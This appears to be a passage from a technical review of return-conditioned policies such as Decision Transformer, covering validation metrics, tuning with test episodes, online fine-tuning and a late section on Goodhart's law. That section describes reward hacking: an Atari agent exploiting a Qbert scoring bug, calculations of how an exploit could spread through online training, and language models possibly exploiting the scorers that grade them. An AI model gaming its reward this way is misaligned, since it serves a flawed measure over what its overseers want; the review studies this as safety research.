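Cowling also measured the validation loss and action error of 700 checkpoints from 70 training runs of ACT, Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA. For ACT, both measures fell a little and then stayed flat. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the validation loss rose from the first checkpoint onward, to between 2 and 5.3 times its starting value. With 200 demonstrations, their action error fell over the same period, by 12 percent for SmolVLA and by up to 29 percent for Diffusion Policy.

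The two measures can move in opposite directions because they measure different things. ACT's loss directly measures error in the actions. Diffusion Policy learns by adding noise to demonstrated actions and predicting that noise, and its loss averages the prediction error over all noise levels. After long training on a few demonstrations, the network pulls any noisy input firmly toward a memorized action. The correct action in a validation demonstration is slightly different, so the network makes confident errors.

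As a simplified example, suppose the correct action is 5.0 and the network always restores a memorized 5.2. The action is nearly right, but if the added noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the network's error in predicting that noise is $0.2/\sigma$ standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the squared error is 4, while a network that had learned nothing and always predicted zero noise would average 1.

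Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run at its first checkpoint, after a tenth of the planned training. Action error at that checkpoint was up to 41 percent higher than at the end of training. Cowling ran robot trials only with the final checkpoints, so it is unknown whether the robot would also have done worse with the first ones.

Earlier studies that Cowling cites did compare checkpoints by success. In robomimic, a 2021 study of robots learning from human demonstrations, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss could perform 50 to 100 percent worse than the best one. In a simulated test, ACT's success rate rose by more than 15 percent while its validation loss changed by about 2 percent, even though that loss measures the actions directly.

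Cowling recommends action error for deciding when to stop training and for catching broken runs, but not for choosing between seeds or types of policy. For arms that fail to start, he proposes showing each model the opening frames of a demonstration and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. He has not yet tested this.

For continuous actions, Decision Transformer's loss is the squared error of the predicted actions, so its validation loss should behave more like ACT's than like Diffusion Policy's. However, it may be prone to standing still because its input includes its own past actions, and Cowling cites work in which policies with access to the past learned to repeat the previous action. All of Cowling's results come from one task on one arm, so the exact correlations may not hold for other robots.

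### Test episodes spent on choosing the target

Validation loss can't help choose the target return for a return-conditioned model, because it does not depend on the target. Researchers generally choose the target with test runs instead. Brandfonbrener and colleagues set aside 10 percent of each dataset for validation, but they chose the target by running 100 test episodes for each candidate and seed and reporting the best result. For Decision Transformer on HalfCheetah, the candidates were 12,000, 9,000 and 6,000, so three seeds required 900 test episodes per dataset. In their point-mass tasks, six candidates and three seeds required 1,800 test episodes, although the training data contained only 100 episodes.

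The procedure was reasonable for their purpose, since they also tuned the competing methods with test runs. But where a method did well, its score reflected information from hundreds of trials that an offline user could not run. Targets based on expert performance, such as those from 2021, likewise use information that a user without an expert would not have.

The problem also affects offline methods that do not condition on return. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue that many researchers choose the *hyperparameters* of offline methods, the settings that training does not learn, by running the trained policies in the test environment. Their papers rarely report how many episodes this took, and some use different settings for each dataset. The reported scores therefore depend on the amount of tuning as well as on the method. Jackson and colleagues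 include Decision Transformer's target return among these settings and write that it greatly increases the amount of tuning needed when the right value is unknown.

They distinguish four situations that papers tend to mix up:

- The user trains one policy and deploys it without any trials.
- The user trains several policies and chooses one with a limited number of trials before deployment.
- The user deploys one of several policies and switches between them according to how they perform.
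- The user deploys one policy and continues to train it on new experience.

Most papers that claim to study offline learning implicitly allow trials before deployment, without stating a limit. Jackson and colleagues propose allowing these trials but counting them. In their protocol, a method consists of an algorithm and a range for each of its settings, and the ranges must be the same for every dataset. They train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from these ranges and record each policy's returns over many episodes. A program then simulates a user who has eight of these policies and a limited number of trials.

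Each simulated trial reveals the return of one episode. The program chooses which policy to try next with a *bandit* algorithm, which ranks policies by their average return so far and adds a bonus for those with few trials. After each trial, the program selects the policy that looks best and records its true average. Repeating the simulation 500 times gives a curve of the score against the number of trials. The usual published score corresponds to the limit of this curve, where trials are unlimited.

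Jackson and colleagues tested ten algorithms in this way, apparently not including Decision Transformer, on nine datasets, and none did well on all of them. ReBRAC, a value-based method with an imitation penalty, ranked first on five datasets for at least one number of trials, and IQL did so on four. Three methods with learned simulators never ranked above sixth except on the walking robots. The papers that introduced these three methods had tested them only on walking robots, so the methods' settings may have been fitted too closely to those tasks.

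More trials did not always lead to a better choice. On Hopper's medium data, some ReBRAC policies had lower average returns than others but higher maximum returns. Jackson and colleagues call these *distractor policies*. Suppose one policy always earns 80, and seven others each earn 100 in 30 percent of episodes and 50 in the rest, for an average of 65. If the user tries the steady policy and one volatile policy once each, the volatile one looks better 30 percent of the time. If the user tries all eight once, at least one volatile policy looks better than the steady one 92 percent of the time. The user mistakes luck for skill, as in the gambling example, but when choosing a policy rather than an action.

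In this protocol, each combination of a trained network and a target would count as a separate policy. Eight networks with three candidate targets make 24 policies, and trying each once takes 24 episodes. A user who can't run any trials should expect a method's average score over its range of settings rather than its best score. For the plain network in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the total score with a fixed target was on average about 80 points lower than with the best target for each dataset.

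## Fine-tuning on new experience: keep the supervised loss or train on reward directly

Anyone who can run a model in its environment can also train it on the resulting episodes, which is called *online fine-tuning*. This is the most direct test of the train-evaluation mismatch, because researchers can start from similar pretrained models, measure the same achieved return and change only the training signal. They can either keep the supervised loss or train the model to increase reward directly.

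### The supervised loop

Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, kept the supervised loss. Their model outputs a normal distribution over actions instead of a single action, and it first trains on recorded data as usual. The program then fills a buffer with the recorded episodes that have the highest returns and repeats four steps:

1. The model acts for a full episode with a target of twice an expert's return. It draws its actions at random from its predicted distribution, so that episodes vary.
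2. The new episode replaces the oldest one in the buffer.
3. The program discards the target and computes the episode's returns-to-go from the rewards the agent actually received. This is *hindsight relabeling*.
4. The model trains on short stretches of the episodes in the buffer, again by predicting the actions.

Step 4 solves the problem

$$\min_\theta J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(\theta) \ge \beta.$$

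$J$ is the average negative log-probability of the actions in the buffer. $H$ is the entropy of the model's predicted actions, a measure of how varied they are, and $\beta$ is the minimum entropy the user sets. The minimum applies to the average over $K$ consecutive steps, so the model can be nearly certain at one step if it is less certain at others. The constraint was one of several changes Zheng and colleagues needed, because an ordinary Decision Transformer collapsed when they trained it online.

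Nothing in this problem rewards a higher return. The loop can improve the policy only when random variation produces a better episode, which relabeling then links to a higher return.

### What happens to a failed attempt

Suppose the user requests 7,200 points from Hopper and the robot falls over after earning 900. Training on this episode with its original label of 7,200 would teach the model to fall over when asked for that score. Relabeling the episode with 900 makes it a correct example of how to earn 900.

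But no term of the loss involves a return of 7,200, so the failure doesn't directly make the same actions less likely the next time the user requests that return. The model's response to 7,200 changes only because it uses the same network for all returns, so training on other returns also affects its output for 7,200.

### When repetition helps

In a stochastic environment, relabeling can make an optimal policy worse. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proves this with a task that has two actions and two outcomes. Each action leads to its own outcome 60 percent of the time and to the other outcome 40 percent of the time. The user requests each outcome equally often. The optimal policy always takes the action more likely to produce the requested outcome, and it succeeds in 60 percent of episodes.

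We now apply one round of relabeling and training to that policy. Among the episodes that ended in the first outcome, 60 percent used the matching action and 40 percent used the other action and reached it by chance. Relabeling makes all of them examples of how to reach the first outcome. The retrained model therefore takes the matching action only 60 percent of the time and succeeds with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, barely better than acting at random. Further rounds or more data do not change this probability.

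The accidents cause this damage because relabeling erases the original request. If the program kept only the episodes that fulfilled their request, the odds of the matching action would rise by a factor of $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ each round. Starting from random choices, the model would take the matching action 60 percent of the time after one round, 69 percent after two and 98 percent after ten. This version is equivalent to an older method, reward-weighted regression, which provably converges to the best policy. But it is useless when the target is twice an expert's return, because no episode would fulfill the request.

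Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explain the problem more generally by splitting each round into two steps:

$$\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_e p(e \mid s)\,\beta(a \mid s, e), \qquad \pi(a \mid s, e) \propto Q(s, a, e)\,\beta(a \mid s).$$

Here $e$ is the requested outcome, and $Q(s,a,e)$ measures how likely that outcome is after action $a$. The left equation averages the agent's behavior over everything the user requested. The right equation reweights that average as perfect supervised training would, which can only improve it. Averaging hurts when different requests need different actions in the same states. It is harmless when the requests lead the agent to separate states, and it can help when similar actions suit all of them. In an example with two tasks, one round lowered the reward by about 13 percent. Eysenbach and colleagues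 prove that repeated rounds can make a policy steadily worse.

Online Decision Transformer largely avoids the averaging problem because it explores with a single target. But if no episode achieves that target, the right-hand equation does not determine how the model responds to it.

Even with an achievable goal, improvement can be slow. In Russo's example of two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, repeatedly imitating the successes would take about 230 rounds to reach a 99 percent preference for the better option. Russo proves that the relative improvement in each round depends on how much the success rate varies among the actions the policy takes, so a policy that always takes the same action in a given state stops improving. This is a good reason to keep a minimum entropy. He also shows how to detect when improvement has stalled, without new trials, by measuring how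 far the retrained policy has moved from the old one.

*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account of when the loop works. In a deterministic environment, the loop converges to a policy that fulfills requests as well as possible. In a nearly deterministic one, the policy is nearly optimal after any finite number of rounds. As the number of rounds goes to infinity, Štrupl and colleagues prove near-optimality only under extra conditions, such as a unique optimal policy, or for a version that mixes some random actions into the policy.

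Mixing uniformly random actions into the policy resembles Online Decision Transformer's entropy constraint, but it limits how often the policy can take the best action. If 10 percent of the policy is uniformly random and one of four actions is best, the policy can take that action at most 92.5 percent of the time. In some random environments, an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities can cause a jump in performance.

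These results assume a finite environment, unlimited data and no errors from the network. They also assume the policy acts at random when no episode has fulfilled a request, so it still explores. A real network extrapolates instead and may repeat the same poor action.

### Why a high target can stall the loop

In *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) argue that the supervised loss teaches the model how the action changes with the return, $\partial a/\partial R$, but that improving an action requires knowing how the return changes with the action, $\partial R/\partial a$.

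Their example has a single decision, an action $a$ between −1 and 1. The reward is $(a+1)^2$ if $a$ is at most 0 and $1-2a$ otherwise, so the best action is 0, with a reward of 1. All the recorded actions are close to −1, where the reward is about 0, or close to 1, where the reward is about −1.

In these data, actions further to the left have higher returns. A network that extrapolated this trend linearly would respond to a requested return of 1 by choosing the leftmost action available. That action would again return about 0, and relabeling would add another example of a mapping the network had already learned. A critic can instead learn the slope of the reward, which is 0.2 at $a = -0.9$ and −2 at $a = 0.9$. Both slopes point toward the peak at 0. In Yan and colleagues' test, the supervised loop never found the peak, but a method with a critic did, with or without the supervised loss.

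Yan and colleagues' formal argument is weaker. They show that Brandfonbrener and colleagues' upper bound on the shortfall between target and achieved return grows faster than the target, and they conclude that the achieved return must fall. But a looser bound permits a larger shortfall without implying one.

### Adding a reward gradient

Yan and colleagues keep the whole loop, including relabeling, and add a critic to the loss:

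$$\|\hat a - a\|^2 - 0.1\,Q(s, \hat a).$$

As in QT, the first term imitates the action $a$ in the buffer, and the second favors actions $\hat a$ to which the critic assigns high values. The critic comes from TD3, a standard value-based method that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating the value of actions. The table gives average scores for four simulated robots after fine-tuning, with the change from their earlier scores in parentheses.

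| Pretraining data | Supervised loss | Reward gradient | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 75.9 (+21.5) | 94.0 (+30.3) | 99.0 (+32.4) |
| Medium-replay | 71.9 (+26.7) | 99.5 (+45.0) | 99.9 (+51.1) |
| Random | 17.6 (+7.6) | 69.4 (+59.6) | 66.3 (+56.2) |

The random data, collected by an agent taking random actions, provide the cleanest comparison because all three versions started at about 10 points. On these data, the reward gradient gained about eight times as many points as the supervised loss. On the other data, the versions started up to 12 points apart, so the final scores partly reflect pretraining. The supervised loop can also do well when the data contain decent episodes. On Hopper's medium data, it gained 49 points and finished at 97.8, ahead of the combination at 89.1.

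Yan and colleagues' other experiments give a reason to keep the supervised loss, despite the robot scores. On a simulated hand that handles objects, the reward gradient alone often failed during fine-tuning, probably because the model forgot its earlier skills after some bad exploration and could not recover. Models trained with both the gradient and the supervised loss kept improving. They also did much better than those trained with the gradient alone on the small and medium AntMaze tasks. The supervised loss thus seems to help the model keep its earlier skills, even where it does little to improve performance.

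Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Decision Transformer*, let the critic influence the supervised term as well. They multiply the squared error on each action by

$$e^{3(Q(s,a) - V(s))},$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of the state. An action with an estimate 0.5 above the state's value counts about 4.5 times as much as one that matches it, and an action 0.5 below counts about a fifth as much. The loss also has a term that favors highly rated actions, as in Yan and colleagues' method. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of buffer as Online Decision Transformer and the same relabeling.

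At test time, Zheng, Shen and colleagues' model proposes one action for each of several target returns, predicts a few steps ahead and takes the action with the highest estimated value. The user no longer has to find the best target, but the targets now serve to generate candidate actions rather than to request a particular return. They report strong results before and after fine-tuning. Since the critic affects the weights, the loss and the choice of action, those results alone can't show which change matters most.

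### Training on reward alone

*Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (Luo and Zhu, 2026) removes the supervised loss from fine-tuning. It adapts PPO and GRPO, which make an action more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. GRPO, developed for language models, needs no critic. It tries several continuations from the same starting point and compares each one with the group's average. If four continuations earn 10, 12, 12 and 14, the last becomes more likely, the first becomes less likely, and the other two get no push either way.

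Both methods reuse episodes from a slightly older version of the policy and correct for the difference with the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, g)}.$$

This correction works only if $g$ is the return input that the model had when it acted. Suppose the model took an action with probability 0.4 when its target was 7,200, and went on to earn 900. With a target of 900, it would have taken that action with probability 0.02. Relabeling the target as 900 therefore changes the denominator from 0.4 to 0.02, and an update that raises the numerator from 0.02 to 0.04 doubles the ratio. Luo and Zhu found that relabeling made training unstable. On Hopper the score rose and then collapsed, and on a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the model learned nothing. Yan and colleagues had earlier gotten poor results from PPO with relabeling, which this problem would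 explain.

GRPO also needed a finer comparison than whole-episode returns. Luo and Zhu reset the simulator to a state from an earlier episode, preferably one where the model is uncertain, and try several short action sequences from there. They evaluate each sequence by letting the run continue for 30 to 400 steps. When they compared whole episodes instead, the model failed to learn on Ant's medium data.

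These are their average scores over three seeds:

| Task and data | Before fine-tuning | Supervised loss | Supervised loss and TD3 | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, random | 12.7 | 20.1 | 82.3 | 107.7 | 106.7 |
| Robots, medium and medium-replay | 59.9 | 85.1 | 111.2 | 116.7 | 129.6 |
| Simulated hand | 13.6 | 8.1 | 97.9 | 65.2 | 109.2 |
| U-shaped AntMaze | 57.5 | 76.5 | 99.5 | 23.5 | 96.9 |

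Luo and Zhu trained for longer than Yan and colleagues, which further tests the claim that the supervised loop stalls. On the random data for Hopper, Walker and Ant, the combination with TD3 went from 68.6 in the earlier runs to 82.3 in the longer ones. The supervised loop went from 22.7 to 20.1, so the extra training apparently did not improve it.

### What matching the metric costs

The comparison with GRPO gives each method the same number of training rounds but not the same amount of experience. Luo and Zhu's methods needed several to tens of times as many interactions with the environment, although they made far fewer updates to the network. That is acceptable in a simulator but could be impractical on a real robot, which also can't return to an earlier state at will. For such cases, Luo and Zhu train a critic to rate the actions. This worked well in their test, but it reintroduces the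 critic that GRPO was meant to avoid.

Reward gradients can also badly degrade a good model. PPO reduced the success rate in one AntMaze task from 50 percent to zero. When Yan and colleagues replaced TD3 with DDPG, its less stable predecessor, the score on Walker's medium data fell from 71.6 to 2.0, even with the supervised loss in place. A larger weight on the critic generally sped up improvement but made training unstable on one of the hand tasks. However, the supervised loop also left performance on the simulated hand worse than before fine-tuning.

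Errors in the critic carry over to the policy, and no single critic worked on every task. The combination with TD3 failed in the large AntMaze tasks. Replacing TD3 with IQL worked there but did poorly on the random robot data, probably because IQL avoids unfamiliar actions, which helps with recorded data but hinders exploration.

Finally, fine-tuning for reward can make the model lose its ability to meet many different targets. Yang and Zhang count Yan and colleagues' method among those that, like QT, favor high-value actions regardless of the target. GRPO trains only on episodes with a high target, and its reward term does nothing to preserve the model's response to lower ones. The supervised loop, by contrast, keeps training the model on every return it achieves. A developer who fine-tunes a game opponent for maximum strength should therefore keep a copy of the earlier model for beginners.

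## When the score is itself a stand-in: conditioning on a high score or maximizing it

Training directly on reward usually raised the achieved return more than the supervised loop did, but this is an advantage only if the reward measures what people want. If it doesn't, a method can collect more reward by exploiting the difference between the two. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes a less reliable guide once people optimize it.

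In the Atari game Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their color, and a high score normally means the player has cleared many levels. In 2018, Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter described an agent that completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. Instead of starting the next level, the game made the cubes blink and gave the agent close to a million points before time ran out.

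The agent did what its training rewarded. A return-conditioned model trained on recordings of ordinary play would be unlikely to find the same bug, because no recorded episode contains it.

### The case for staying close to the recordings

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds a safety argument on this difference, starting with an analogy to image generation. A program that adjusts an image to make a classifier as certain as possible that it shows a cat produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. An image generator given the caption "cat" produces a normal-looking cat, because it learned to reproduce pictures with such captions. The post suggests that an agent that maximizes reward is like the program that adjusts the image, while a model that imitates high-scoring episodes is like the image generator.

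The recordings can also contain information that the reward function lacks. If people never knock over a vase in the recordings, a model that imitates them is unlikely to do so, even if the reward function ignores vases. For the same reason, the model is less likely to discover deception or ways to cheat the score. Training on recordings, like other offline methods, also avoids dangerous trial and error.

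This approach limits capability, since a model that imitates people will not do much better than the best of them. As a remedy, the post proposes the supervised loop of Online Decision Transformer, which trains the model on its own new episodes. This is meant to make new behavior common slowly enough for people to notice and correct it. All of this is conjecture, since the post calls its safety arguments suggestive sketches and proposes experiments but reports none.

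### Three ways to choose the target

How closely the model stays to the recordings depends on how the user asks for a high return. The post distinguishes three rules:

- **Fixed value.** The user requests a return that would be good enough and keeps it constant.
- **Percentile.** The program requests a return in the top few percent of past returns, so the target rises as the agent improves.
- **Exponential weighting.** The program multiplies the probability of each return $R$ by $e^{R/\beta}$ and draws a target from the result. A smaller $\beta$ favors high returns more strongly.

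Suppose that 90 percent of the recorded episodes show ordinary play with a return of 1, 9.9 percent show skilled play with a return of 2, and 0.1 percent exploit a bug for a return of 10. The user wants skilled play. A perfectly trained model in a deterministic game would behave like this:

| Rule | Ordinary | Skilled | Exploit | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (behavior cloning) | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.11 |
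| Fixed value of 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 |
| Top 10 percent | 0% | 99% | 1% | 2.08 |
| Exponential, $\beta = 2$ | 78% | 14% | 8% | 1.84 |
| Exponential, $\beta = 1$ | 10% | 3% | 87% | 8.89 |

Drawing from the top tenth of the episodes makes each of them at most ten times as probable, so the exploit's probability can't exceed 1 percent. Exponential weighting has no such limit, and with $\beta = 1$ it makes the exploit about 870 times as probable. With the milder weighting of $\beta = 2$, the model exploits the bug eight times as often as under the percentile rule and has a lower average return.

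The post favors the percentile rule, and its main concern is exponential weighting. A fixed value of 2 does best in this example, but a user who requested the highest return in the data would get only the exploit.

### Why exponential weighting amounts to maximizing reward with a penalty

Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability of episode $\tau$ under the recorded behavior and $R(\tau)$ its return. Exponential weighting produces the distribution

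$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $R(\tau) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{p(\tau)} + \beta \log Z$. For any other distribution $\pi$, averaging this over its episodes and subtracting $\beta$ times its divergence from the recordings gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

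The left side is the average return minus a penalty for departing from the recorded behavior. The $\beta \log Z$ term on the right is the same for every $\pi$, and the divergence from $\pi^*$ is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Exponential weighting therefore gives exactly the policy that maximizes the average return minus this penalty.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains this result for language models, which developers often train to maximize a reward while staying close to an earlier version of the model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for episodes with many steps.

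In the example with $\beta = 1$, the numbers are:

| Policy | Average return | Penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded behavior | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Always skilled play | 2.0 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| Always the exploit | 10.0 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Exponential weighting | 8.9 | 5.7 | 3.2 |

The penalty grows only with the logarithm of an episode's rarity, so it is weak against rare episodes with very high returns. The penalty for always choosing a one-in-a-thousand episode is 6.9, and for a one-in-a-million episode it is 13.8, whereas the Qbert bug yielded nearly a million points.

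Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the best policy for a language model is to produce only the text with the highest reward, which would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect. The penalty preserves variety but does not correct errors in the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports evidence that an explicit penalty raises the proxy reward a model gets at a given distance from the original model, without raising the true reward.

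The other two rules fit the same formula if the reward is zero for every acceptable episode and minus infinity for the rest. So conditioning and maximizing differ less than the cat analogy suggests. The percentile rule is safer in the example because it counts a return of 10 no more than a return of 2, and capping the reward could give some of the same protection when maximizing.

The equivalence also requires that the agent determine the whole episode, which is true of a language model writing a text but not of an agent in a random environment. In the earlier choice between a sure 10 and a 1 percent chance of 100, assume the behavior policy picks each option equally often. With $\beta = 10$, maximizing the average return with a penalty leads the agent to gamble 29 percent of the time. A program that draws a return by exponential weighting and conditions the model on it gambles 99 percent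 of the time, because the weighting treats lucky returns in the recordings as if the agent could repeat them.

### Exponential weighting in Multi-Game Decision Transformer

The single network that Lee and colleagues trained on 41 Atari games uses a close relative of exponential weighting. Before every action, the program draws a target from the network's predicted returns $P(R)$ according to

$$\log P(R) + \kappa R, \qquad \kappa = 10.$$

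Here $\kappa$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. As written, the formula multiplies the network's predicted probability of each return by a weight that grows about 22,000-fold with each additional point, so the program nearly always picks one of the highest returns that are plausible under the network's prediction.

Choosing a new target at every step might seem to compound the preference for high returns. In a deterministic game with perfect predictions, it does not. The probability of an action becomes proportional to

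$$p(a \mid h)\ \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\kappa R} \mid h, a\big],$$

where $h$ is the history and $R$ the return still to come. This is also the probability of that action if the program weights whole episodes once at the start, since the rewards already received multiply every option by the same factor. In a random game, it would also reward luck.

The network outperformed behavior cloning in 31 of the 41 games. Lee and colleagues also tried drawing 128 returns from the predictions and using the highest, which worked about as well. This method can make a return at most 128 times as probable as it is in the distribution it draws from, so limiting the preference for high returns apparently did little harm to performance. But the limit applies to each step separately, and the increases can multiply over many steps.

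In several games, the network's three best test episodes also beat the best recorded one, which suggests that a network can stay close to the data and still improve on it somewhat. The test was easier, though, because it left out the sticky actions that had disrupted play in the recordings. None of these scores show whether the network exploited bugs.

### How far the recordings protect the agent

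The post's argument holds only if the requested return is one that the recordings cover. Online Decision Transformer, its main example, conditions on twice an expert's return, so it is not guaranteed to imitate anyone. The same problem arises when the agent reaches an unfamiliar state. One commenter on the post pointed out that a model trained on people who keep away from vases has no example of what to do once it gets too close to one.

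Another commenter noted that individually normal actions can together form an abnormal plan. If the percentile rule selects from the top 10 percent separately at each of three steps, a plan that needs three particular choices can become 1,000 times as probable. The increase is limited to a factor of ten only if the rule applies to the whole episode.

Experiments support the idea that recorded data can make up for a bad reward function. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in Hopper's data with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. A value-based offline method often still outperformed both the behavior policy and behavior cloning, and the robot stayed upright longer.

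Li and colleagues explain that offline methods avoid actions that lead away from the data, and people tend to stop recording after a failure, so staying within the data favors long, successful episodes. They saw similar effects with several other methods, including Decision Transformer. When all rewards are zero, every return-to-go is zero, so Decision Transformer becomes behavior cloning and any good behavior must come from the data.

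This supports the vase argument, but the protection depends on how good the recordings are. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, where some recorded episodes end in lava, behavior cloning fails, while a cautious value-based method succeeds even with the wrong rewards. They also warn that if the data are biased against what the user wants, even the correct reward may not produce the right behavior.

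Online training weakens the protection further, because the agent's own episodes join the training data and become more likely under the model. In the comments on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, the author and a critic disagreed about how quickly this would happen. The critic expected a single episode with an enormous score to change the agent's behavior at once. The author replied that the model has to predict all the stored high-scoring episodes, and that one exploit among 500 would barely change it.

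A simple calculation partly supports each of them. Suppose that a buffer of 10,000 episodes contains one that exploits a bug, and that the program requests a return in the top 5 percent, the range of the best 500 episodes. An exact model would then exploit the bug in 0.2 percent of its new episodes. Once 10,000 new episodes have replaced the old ones, the buffer contains 20 exploits and the rate rises to 4 percent. After the next 10,000 episodes, it is 80 percent. People would have thousands of episodes in which to notice the bug, but the number of exploits grows twentyfold in each round.

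The post suggests always keeping half of the training data human. In the same calculation, the rate then rises from 0.2 to 2, 20 and 100 percent, so this slows the takeover but doesn't prevent it. A real network could change faster or slower than an exact model. The post's proposed experiments would measure this, for example by checking whether and how quickly an agent trained this way learns the Qbert bug.

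### Language models with quality labels

Researchers applied the same idea to language models by labeling texts with their scores and then asking for the best label. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used it to make GPT-2 large, an early language model, less toxic. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The model continues a set of prompts with the best label in its input, and an automatic toxicity detector scores the results.
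2. The program adds the new texts to a pool, sorts the pool by score and divides it into five equal groups, each with its own label.
3. The model trains to predict the texts from their labels, with a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2.

Asking for the best label is a percentile rule because it targets the top 20 percent of a pool that keeps improving. Lu and colleagues compared the method with PPO, which also used a penalty but trained directly on the detector's score. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model, stands in for fluency. Lower is better in every column.

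| Model | Average toxicity of the worst continuation | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |

Quark did slightly better than PPO on toxicity and changed fluency less. But the detector that provided the training score also measured toxicity in the test, so both methods could have exploited its errors without this showing in the results. Human raters, who provide a better check, found Quark's texts less toxic than the original model's in 21 percent of comparisons and more toxic in 7 percent. They found no overall difference between Quark and PPO on these prompts, with each rated less toxic in 12 percent of comparisons. On story prompts, which neither method had trained on, they rated Quark less toxic in 15 percent of comparisons and PPO less toxic in 8 percent.

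Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, introduced labels much earlier, when the model first learns from large amounts of text. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and used an automatic score to mark each sentence as good or bad. The model learned from both kinds, and the user then asked for good ones. The average toxicity score of its output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training.

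Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared these labels with discarding bad documents, training against bad sentences and two ways of weighting sentences by reward. Across tests on toxicity, personal information and programming style, labelling was the only method that always gave one of the best trade-offs between limiting unwanted text and preserving general ability. As with Decision Transformer on Atari, the network could learn from bad examples without having to reproduce them. However, the tests again used the same scorers that had provided the labels.

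### Comparisons with direct reward optimization since 2025

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the score labels with written comments, such as a remark that an answer is correct but too long. The model learned to predict its earlier answers from the comments they had received. It then answered new questions with positive comments in its input, received new comments and trained on those. GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, wrote the comments and gave the scores for a comparison with GRPO.

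All versions started from the same model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers:

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Conditioning, earlier answers only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| Conditioning, with online training | 38.7 | 47.8 |
| Best version with GRPO | 38.4 | 47.5 |

Conditioning matched direct reward optimization, and on mathematics nearly all of the gain came from online training. The mathematics experiments are also a better test of Goodhart's law than the toxicity experiments because their final measure, correct answers, is separate from the judge's score. During training, GRPO reached higher judge scores than conditioning did, but not higher accuracy.

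Luo and colleagues conclude that conditioning avoids exploiting the judge. Their results fit that conclusion but don't show that GRPO's extra points came from exploits. The judge scored overall quality, so GRPO may have earned those points with answers that were clearer but not correct more often.

Luo and colleagues found a clear case of online training shifting what counts as a normal answer length. When the requested comments included praise for brevity, the model wrote shorter answers and received that praise, and training on the results shortened its answers again. The loss also became unstable. After they removed comments about length, the answers grew steadily longer. A supervised loss therefore does not prevent this kind of drift when the model generates its own data.

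In robotics, conditioning on a quality label has moved beyond small tests. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a robot model, $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. A critic estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds. If an action improves that estimate by more than a threshold, the model's training input includes the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". When the robot performs a task after training, the input always contains the positive label.

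The label depends on the critic's estimates as well as on how one episode ended, so a lucky ending has less influence on it. The threshold resembles the percentile rule. Amin and colleagues could have used an exponent instead to strengthen the preference for good actions, but they note that large exponents can push a robot toward extreme, aggressive movements.

Adding data from the robot's own attempts and from human corrections more than doubled successful tasks per hour for espresso and varied laundry. Amin and colleagues also used the same data to train policies for folding T-shirts and shorts with PPO and with a method that weights actions by their advantage. Both policies were much slower than the conditioned model. But PPO works best on new data from the current policy, so this comparison shows that conditioning makes better use of old data. It doesn't show that conditioning would perform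 better with unlimited new trials.

Another of their experiments shows how closely behavior can follow the definition of success. The robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing down, so they counted a fold as successful only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. The reward came from people's judgments of each attempt, so a fault the raters overlooked would presumably have remained.

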